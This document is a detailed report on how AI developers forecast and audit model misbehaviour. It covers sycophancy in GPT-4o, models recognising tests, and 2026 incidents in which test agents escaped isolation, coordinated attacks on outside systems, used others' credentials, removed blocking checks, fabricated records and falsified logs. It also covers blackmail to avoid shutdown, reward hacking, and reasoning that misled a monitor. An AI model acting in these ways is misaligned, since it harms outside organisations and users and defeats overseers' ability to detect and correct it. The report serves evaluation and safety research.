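These comparisons would also miss errors that the grader makes consistently. The same grader counts misbehaviour before and after release, so if it overlooks a subtle kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate. The researchers had validated their graders, but to detect dishonesty, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to infer what it intended. A later model might reason less legibly or hide its intentions.

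Some forecasts also cannot be checked. If a forecast of bad behavior leads a developer to retrain a model or cancel its release, nobody will find out how the original version would have behaved in use. The only forecasts with known outcomes are for models that the developer judged good enough to release.

### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can reveal faults nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But they ran the search after they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common.

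The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in 0.003 per cent of replies or more, which is about one in 35,000. A search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in such a sample, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The statistics are sound if the search notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The search did rediscover one known fault, but this is weak evidence for that assumption, since it could be good at finding odd uses of a browser and bad at finding subtle flattery.

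### Agents and public conversations

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot. It may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files and websites, and those files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

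The researchers tried their simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. When the simulator had none of these resources, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds using GPT-5.4's judgements, so a stronger model might still notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed.

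Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which Yu and colleagues used to estimate how common different requests are. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, when guessing would be right in 50 per cent. Replaying public conversations is too inaccurate to decide a close choice between models, but an outside tester could use it to question a developer's claim that a type of failure is very rare.

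WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, so it may work less well for other companies' models. Even OpenAI's own conversations go out of date. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better.

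### What ordinary conversations can't show

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Suppose one conversation in ten million comes from someone trying to make a chemical weapon. A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of these. If it includes one and the new model refuses, the developer has learned only how the model responded once.

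A bigger sample would help only partly. Someone planning an attack has good reason to use a Temporary Chat or forbid OpenAI to use the data, and the study leaves out both kinds of conversation. A more capable model may also attract criminals who had no use for the old one, and their conversations can't be in a sample from before its release. The simulation also covers only the next reply, although an attacker who gets a refusal will usually try something else. (In early experiments, simulating more of the conversation didn't noticeably improve the researchers' estimates, but those estimates concerned ordinary use.)

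Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. That could make failures in known kinds of rare conversation easier to measure, but not failures that arise only when people do something new with the model. A developer still needs evidence from people who deliberately try to get the model to help with weapons.

### Models that recognise tests

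Evaluation awareness may also make models behave differently in tests than in use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from a test or from ordinary use. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests and, by OpenAI's figures, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

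A model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about it while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment test runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The researchers also looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the story of the task, such as an agent wondering how many marks it will lose for asking permission. Metagaming occurred in 62 to 76 per cent of alignment test runs and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

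Awareness of being tested distorts a model's score only if it changes what the model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved on a test of whether an agent respects warnings with how they behaved in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the test, although people usually expect awareness to make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and that the real cases came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

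The models probably misunderstood the test. Suppose an agent finds a note in a folder telling it not to delete the files. It will leave them alone if it thinks the test is about respecting warnings, but may delete them to show that it can't be fooled if it thinks the test is about ignoring instructions planted by an attacker. According to Infobae, the models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about planted instructions.

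Those two figures alone could mean that confusing cases lead to both bad guesses and bad decisions, so Hsu and Arnesen also told the models what the test was for. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose improved the results substantially, and naming a wrong one made them worse. A tester who finds that a model has recognised a test should check what purpose the model inferred before deciding whether the score is too high or too low.

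The study covers six models from one company, and its test cases only approximately match real ones. It also doesn't rule out a model strategically behaving well in tests to get released. Such a model would need to guess correctly whether it is being tested, and more capable models may guess better.

### Fixed tests, observation and audits

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* set out how the company combines three kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses:

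| Evidence | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing models on failures that the developer already knows about | New failures, and behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test |
| Observation during training and use | Finding failures in a wide range of real work | Rare failures, failures that monitors don't notice, and anything that safeguards block |
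| Audits by AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour | Finding rare or dangerous failures and testing whether safeguards stop them | How often the failures occur in ordinary use |

In June, OpenAI said that models didn't seem able to tell simulated conversations from real ones. It now warns that models may recognize simulated conversations too, by noticing inconsistencies in the invented tool responses. The warning doesn't contradict the June figures, which came from older models and mostly from chat, but it means OpenAI will have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

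Fixed tests can still help rank models even when their scores are too low or too high. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

The audits found agents that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and made up replacement records without telling the user. These findings prove that such failures are possible. According to RBC-Ukraine's account of the post, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources and don't show how often the problems arise in real work. A developer can fix the faults the auditors find, but if one model's audit finds ten faults and another's finds five, the second model isn't necessarily safer, because its auditors may have had less time.

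In its post, OpenAI argues that the three kinds of evidence are stronger together than any one alone. This is right as long as each can correct the others. For example, a fixed test may suggest that agents ignore warnings half the time, while observation may show that they rarely do so in practice. It is less clear how to interpret an audit that finds an alarming failure nobody has seen in deployment. The failure could be very rare, or monitors could be unable to detect it, and the post gives no rule for deciding between the two.

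A test's scores may predict how a model behaves in use, but a more demanding check is whether training the model to do better on the test also improves that behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new tests from failures it saw during internal use, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is better evidence of relevance than a correlation across models, although it comes from the company that did the training.

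### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

All this evidence concerns what a model writes or does. It doesn't show whether the model's help would let somebody carry out an attack, and a developer can't wait for real attacks to find out. Researchers can instead check whether test scores predict what people manage to do in a safe version of the task.

Models score well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored from 55 to 61 per cent. Novices with a model's help scored 28 per cent. The studies behind these figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that novices fail to get much of a model's knowledge from it, even when the task is only to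 answer questions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models' knowledge helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use AI, namely the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

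The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Nobody would have expected this from the models' test scores. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

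Some of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore slightly hinder success or more than double it, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely. They designed this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

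So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so its main result doesn't show that AI didn't help. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. That sensitivity is lower than that of the weak test in the release example, which had no practical value.

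The trial tells us more about why good test scores didn't lead to good laboratory work. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice has to know what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

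Why the novices failed matters for forecasts about newer models. A more knowledgeable model might help them a great deal if the problem was bad advice, but not much if it was a lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reanalyses the chat records and laboratory notebooks and points towards bad advice. In the DNA task, the original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

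The 41 per cent figure is probably too high for the whole group, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. They work at RAND and at SecureBio, which developed the virology test. SecureBio has some interest in showing that knowledge matters, but the notebooks could have shown the opposite.

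Hong and colleagues list other reasons not to treat their result as a worst case. The participants were novices who had only four hours' training in using AI and couldn't get help from other people, so the result doesn't apply to a trained biologist or a team. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

As of early December 2026, no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out. Newer benchmarks include the one in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which has 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but they test whether an agent can interpret an experiment, not whether a novice can perform one. For a developer deciding about a current model, the 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that a high score means a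 large benefit to novices, but it isn't evidence that the developer's own model offers little benefit.

Repeating the trial with current models would settle more, but at the success rates seen in 2025 it would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured how far each person gets instead of who finishes. But partial progress towards making a virus doesn't show that someone would succeed, so they would also need to find out how often people who get that far go on to finish.

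## Learning from failures that no test was looking for

Some failures involve behaviour that nobody had thought to forecast, so the developer has no forecast to check. Calculator hacking was a mild example. A missing test isn't always the cause of such a failure, though a team's first instinct is usually to add one to the suite. The right repair depends on the cause, and to find it the team can pick a fact that would have warned it and ask whether anyone measured that fact or could have. If someone did measure it, the team can ask whether the measurement was right and whether the result influenced the decision.

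| What the review finds | What to repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody measured the fact, although they could have | Add a test |
| Nobody could have measured it beforehand | Release to fewer people first, watch closely, and keep a way to reverse the release |
| Somebody measured it, but the result carried no weight | Change who sees such results and what they can stop |
| Somebody measured it wrongly | Correct the measure, and recheck earlier decisions that relied on it |

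### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the old version. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It attributes the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback from users.

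OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company tracks their ratings and usage. Experts also talked to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they didn't name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the users who had tried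 it liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, but OpenAI could have added one. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Outside the company, Ren and colleagues had included a sycophancy test in their 2024 comparison. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but a flattering chatbot can also give bad advice to users who mean no harm.

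The experts' unease was also a measurement, though a crude one, and it carried too little weight. OpenAI says it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it tracked. A remark like "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a favourable percentage if nobody has agreed in advance whether such a remark can stop a release. Even if the remark alone wasn't enough to stop this one, somebody could have asked the experts what felt off and spent a day testing it, for example with a prompt from a user who plans to quit his job tomorrow to sell a product that nobody has wanted so far.

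The user ratings were misleading. They measure whether people like a reply, which is a proxy for whether the reply is good for them, and people can like flattery that isn't good for them. The company had also trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some users opt in to try new versions early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This commitment probably matters most, because the next strange behaviour may have nothing to do with flattery. But OpenAI didn't say how serious an expert's doubt must be to block a release. Sycophancy is now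 easier to check, since Gray Swan's tracker scores it.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The isolation meant to keep the models off the internet had failed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in total.

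Both companies had run the tests without the safeguards in their released products to find out what the models themselves could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software of the released ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour, but they show what the companies had not been measuring.

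One gap in testing was behaviour over long runs. In July, OpenAI described an internal model built to work for long periods. Earlier models had given up when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI had told it to post some results only on the company's chat service, but after about an hour's effort it also published them on a public website. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. A ten-minute test would show neither problem. Longer tests are expensive, and testers have to judge the whole run because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence is not.

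OpenAI's own results already contained another warning. The test behind the Hugging Face attack, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. By OpenAI's count, those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible. OpenAI knew which tasks its models had never solved, but not from the scores what the models did when they failed, because a model gets the same score on an impossible task whether it reports that it is stuck or attacks another company.

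The results also did not show how the agents affected one another. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR found that roughly 1,200 exchanged messages, that about 700 joined the attack, and that together they achieved things none could have achieved alone. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. That agent might well have passed a test if it had been tested alone. Other agents refused to take part.

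Testing single agents more often would not have filled this gap. Suppose one agent in 1,000 starts an attack when it is alone. Among 10,000 isolated agents, about ten would. If each of those ten can recruit 20 others, 210 agents could be involved, but a tester who only observes agents one at a time can't estimate how many others each attacker would recruit.

The third missing fact concerned the test environment rather than the models. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Neither company knew, though they could have found out by checking the connection before each test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now calls for testers to do this and to confirm that each task can be solved. It also calls for prompts to tell the model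 not to use the internet, instead of stating that there is no internet, because the instruction still applies if somebody has set up the environment wrongly.

An unnoticed fault of this kind can also make the score misleading. A test meant to measure what one agent can do alone measures something else if the agent can get help from outside or from other agents.

### Warnings that nobody used

Some of the evidence was already in transcripts Anthropic had kept, but the company says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation runs afterwards. A small sample would probably have missed the incidents. A random 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs, for example, would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six in which Claude broke into real systems.

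Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed.

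The information existed but hadn't reached the people who needed it, so another test would not have solved this problem. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had in July might not have done as well, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after learning what the agents had done.

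### Explanations that changed

The companies also had to work out why the models behaved this way, and a wrong explanation can lead to the wrong test. In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly described their surroundings as simulated. It revised this view in September, after its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

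Anthropic now identifies two faults: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. A monitor can make the same mistake. One type Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

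OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the search for solutions online was a primary driver, but also that many agents carried on because of what they believed about the scoring. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. If METR is right, testing whether agents steal an answer key would miss much of the problem, and testers should also examine what agents do when they are unsure how their work will be scored.

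METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and these were often unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise in which the model got mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and the task had no permitted solution.

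Anthropic has now built a simulation in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

A test copied closely from an incident mostly prepares a team for the same incident. The team can learn more by varying the setting. For example, it could ask an accounting agent to balance books that are missing a receipt, then record whether the agent reports the gap or invents a receipt.

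### What incident databases add

Incident databases let a team learn from failures at other organisations. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI systems. The maker of a shopping assistant can look up what went wrong with other assistants and check whether its own tests would have caught the same fault. Even a single disclosure can be useful. Anthropic's search found the company's own incidents only after OpenAI had reported one.

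To build a test from an entry, another team needs to know the circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what conditions and safeguards were in place, and how the agent's reasoning developed. It also wants them to ask whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fix would address the cause. A news story about a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice may include none of these details.

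Databases contain only the failures that somebody noticed and chose to report. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the unauthorised posting of results at least ten weeks after it happened. It also quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would apparently not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under California's law, companies send their assessments of risks from internal use to a state office, which doesn't have to publish them.

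Companies that search harder for incidents tend to find more, so ranking companies by how few they report would reward those that don't look. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as severe. This search also found the four known incidents again, though that is easier than finding an unfamiliar one.

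Investigators may also soften a report to keep companies willing to cooperate. METR says it knew its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and disclosing the pressure helps readers allow for it.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how common a failure is. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while the rate in its simulation was about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Both figures can be right because few of the original runs put a model in the simulated situation. A database would contain three entries and neither rate, so it can show that a failure is possible, but not how much of the total is due to how often models faced the situation and how much to how likely they were to fail in it.

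### Foreseeable and unforeseeable omissions

Developers could object that such reviews are unfair, because after any failure somebody can think of a test that would have revealed it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, when he asked people how likely different outcomes of historical events were, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than others did. Reviewers of an AI failure also know the outcome, and they have little reason to look up worries about releases that went well.

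A review can partly correct for this by relying on what people had written down before the failure. If they had already named the hazard and had a practical way to measure it, the omission was foreseeable. Sycophancy in GPT-4o meets this standard. So does the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. The prompt said there was no connection, so somebody had thought the point important enough to mention, but nobody had checked it. Cooperation among hundreds of agents seems less foreseeable, at least until OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in May. Claude's recklessness falls in between, because Anthropic knew of the tendency but not how severe it could be.

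A team judging whether an ignored warning deserved more weight also needs to know how often the same warning came before a release that went well. Suppose expert testers called 10 of the last 40 updates "slightly off", and two of the 40 went badly, both among those 10. The failure rate was then 5 per cent overall and 20 per cent for the updates the testers flagged, which may justify a few days of further tests but perhaps not cancelling the update. If the testers had flagged 35 of the 40, including the two failures, the rate for flagged updates would be only about 6 per cent. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update give no such figures. Other teams could collect them by having reviewers read old release records without knowing which releases failed.

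When a developer could not have foreseen a gap in its tests, it is fairer to judge it by how quickly it noticed the failure and limited the damage. OpenAI began to restore the old GPT-4o within four days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. OpenAI is right that no fixed test suite can anticipate every behaviour, which may explain why nobody had a test for agents messaging one another. But it doesn't explain why the people who restarted the tests in July hadn't learned what one team saw in May.

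## Searching for risks that nobody has listed

Incident reviews can begin only after something has gone wrong, but developers can also search for unlisted risks before a release. The EU's code requires developers who sign its section on the most capable models to do this. A search may find nothing because little is left to find or because the search was poor, so a team also has to test its search.

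### Mapping what benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, named after the American defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns" in 2002. The matrix has two dimensions: awareness, which is whether people are conscious of a risk, and understanding, which is whether they have evidence of how it arises.

| Category | What it means | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
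|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | People are aware of the risk and have evidence about it | Fixed prompts that check for social bias or try familiar jailbreaks | 170 |
| Known unknowns | People expect the risk but don't yet understand it well | Programs that search for new jailbreaks | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Researchers have documented the problem, but safety testers don't look for it | Road scenes unlike those in a self-driving system's training data | 5 |
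| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the behaviour | Groups of models that interact, which may start to copy one another like a herd | 2 |

For a homework chatbot, insults are a known known, and a jailbreak that some pupil will invent next month is a known unknown. If linguists have long known that language software works badly with a local dialect but the chatbot's safety team hasn't read their work, the weakness is an unknown known. Nobody can give a current example of an unknown unknown, but calculator hacking was one until somebody noticed it.

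Even if a quarter of the 170 belonged in other categories, about 60 per cent of the benchmarks would still test for known knowns. The counts for the small categories are less reliable. Yu and colleagues define unknown unknowns as unforeseen behaviours for which no data exist. Nobody can write a test for a behaviour before noticing it, so "unknown unknown" has to describe how researchers discovered the behaviour, while "known known" describes what a test contains. One of the two benchmarks in the last row consists of questions that a language model wrote about behaviours its makers had chosen, so another coder could reasonably classify it as a search for known unknowns.

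The categories also don't separate fixed tests from ongoing searches. Yu and colleagues count 186 benchmarks that use fixed data, but only 170 benchmarks are known knowns, so at least 16 of the other 40 must use fixed data too.

Counting benchmarks is also different from counting risks, since 50 of the 170 might test for the same thing. A sample of benchmarks will contain little open-ended work, because people who search without a fixed list rarely publish their results as a benchmark. The matrix is more useful for helping a team plan its own work. The third row is probably the easiest to fill, because the research already exists and the team only has to ask specialists in neighbouring fields what usually goes wrong.

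### Searching without a fixed list

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by AI agents | Failures that need a long conversation or the use of tools | Situations unlike the ones the auditors start from |
| Tests written by a model | Tendencies that show only across many questions | Behaviour that nobody thought to ask about |
| Clustering of outputs | Unexpected groups within a familiar category | Failures that are very rare or look like ordinary text |
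| Consulting affected people | Harms that depend on somebody's circumstances | Harms that people can't notice or haven't yet met |

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that uses AI agents to audit models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An AI auditor turns it into a conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools, and the program then scores and summarises what the model did. Anthropic says researchers can test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of their own work. The first trial applied 111 seed instructions to 14 leading models and produced cases of deception, undermining of oversight, and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model.

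Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with changes meant to make the conversations harder to recognise as tests. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that a third version came out in May, when Anthropic handed the project to an independent non-profit. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. For Mythos Preview, it also let its auditing agent give the model real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code. Anthropic thinks this made some audits more realistic but has not measured by how much.

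This kind of audit is only partly open-ended, because the seed instructions are themselves a list. If every seed puts the model in a position to sabotage a company, researchers will learn little about how it treats a lonely teenager. They can widen the list by starting from a failure they have already found. In 2025, for example, researchers reported that models in simulations would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since described four more failures of agents in high-stakes simulations, including secretly changing code, helping with fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. This approach is good at finding failures similar to a known one but less likely to find unrelated ones.

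Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, has a narrower use. A researcher must first name a behaviour, and the program then generates situations to measure it. That makes it a natural next step after an audit has found something odd.

Models can also write ordinary test questions. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write questions about a wide range of behaviours, far more than people could have written in the same time. Surprisingly, larger models did worse than smaller ones on some of the tests, a pattern that someone writing 50 questions by hand might never have seen. But a model that has the same gaps as the model under test may not write the questions that would expose them.

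Clustering groups existing prompts or replies by meaning. A program converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, then divides them into groups. People read a few examples from each group and decide what they have in common. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which requests with the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, such as planning an attack and writing fiction about one. Some innocent-looking requests ended up near the dangerous ones because they drew harmful replies. A tester who relied on the labels would have missed both patterns. But clustering can only sort what is in the data, and somebody still has to recognise that a group is harmful.

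People who use a system, or are subject to its decisions, may know things about it that no transcript contains. A blind woman who asks a chatbot to read out medicine labels knows which of its mistakes she couldn't catch. Yu and colleagues suggest involving such people in the design of tests, and giving outsiders a place to submit new failures and get credit once someone has checked them. This takes time and money, and it can miss failures that the people affected can't see. For example, a man denied a loan because of a biased model may know only that the bank rejected his application.

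### Planting faults to test the search

Airports test their security checks by sending staff through with fake weapons. AI developers can similarly train a fault into a model on purpose and see whether auditors find it. This gives some evidence on Pan's question of how likely tests are to detect a misaligned model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers chose 14 faults. Some, such as flattery, appear in nearly any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, as when a model slightly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions or gives nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each fault in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also by two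 methods, which made 56 faulty models (14 × 2 × 2).

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the faulty model, and in most comparisons it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examine a model's internal calculations helped with some of the models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the faulty models. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, the auditor did worse with nine of the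 12 tools than with chat alone.

These percentages therefore can't be taken as the sensitivity of alignment audits. Nobody knows which of the 56 models, if any, has a fault like one that would arise by accident in a leading model. The experiment made the auditor's task easier than a real one. The auditor started with the information that a fault was present, wrong guesses carried no penalty, and faults from such narrow training may leave clearer traces than accidental ones. But the auditor was a small model with little time, and a company's own audit would use a larger model and allow more time. The success rates also don't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model, because every model in the set was faulty.

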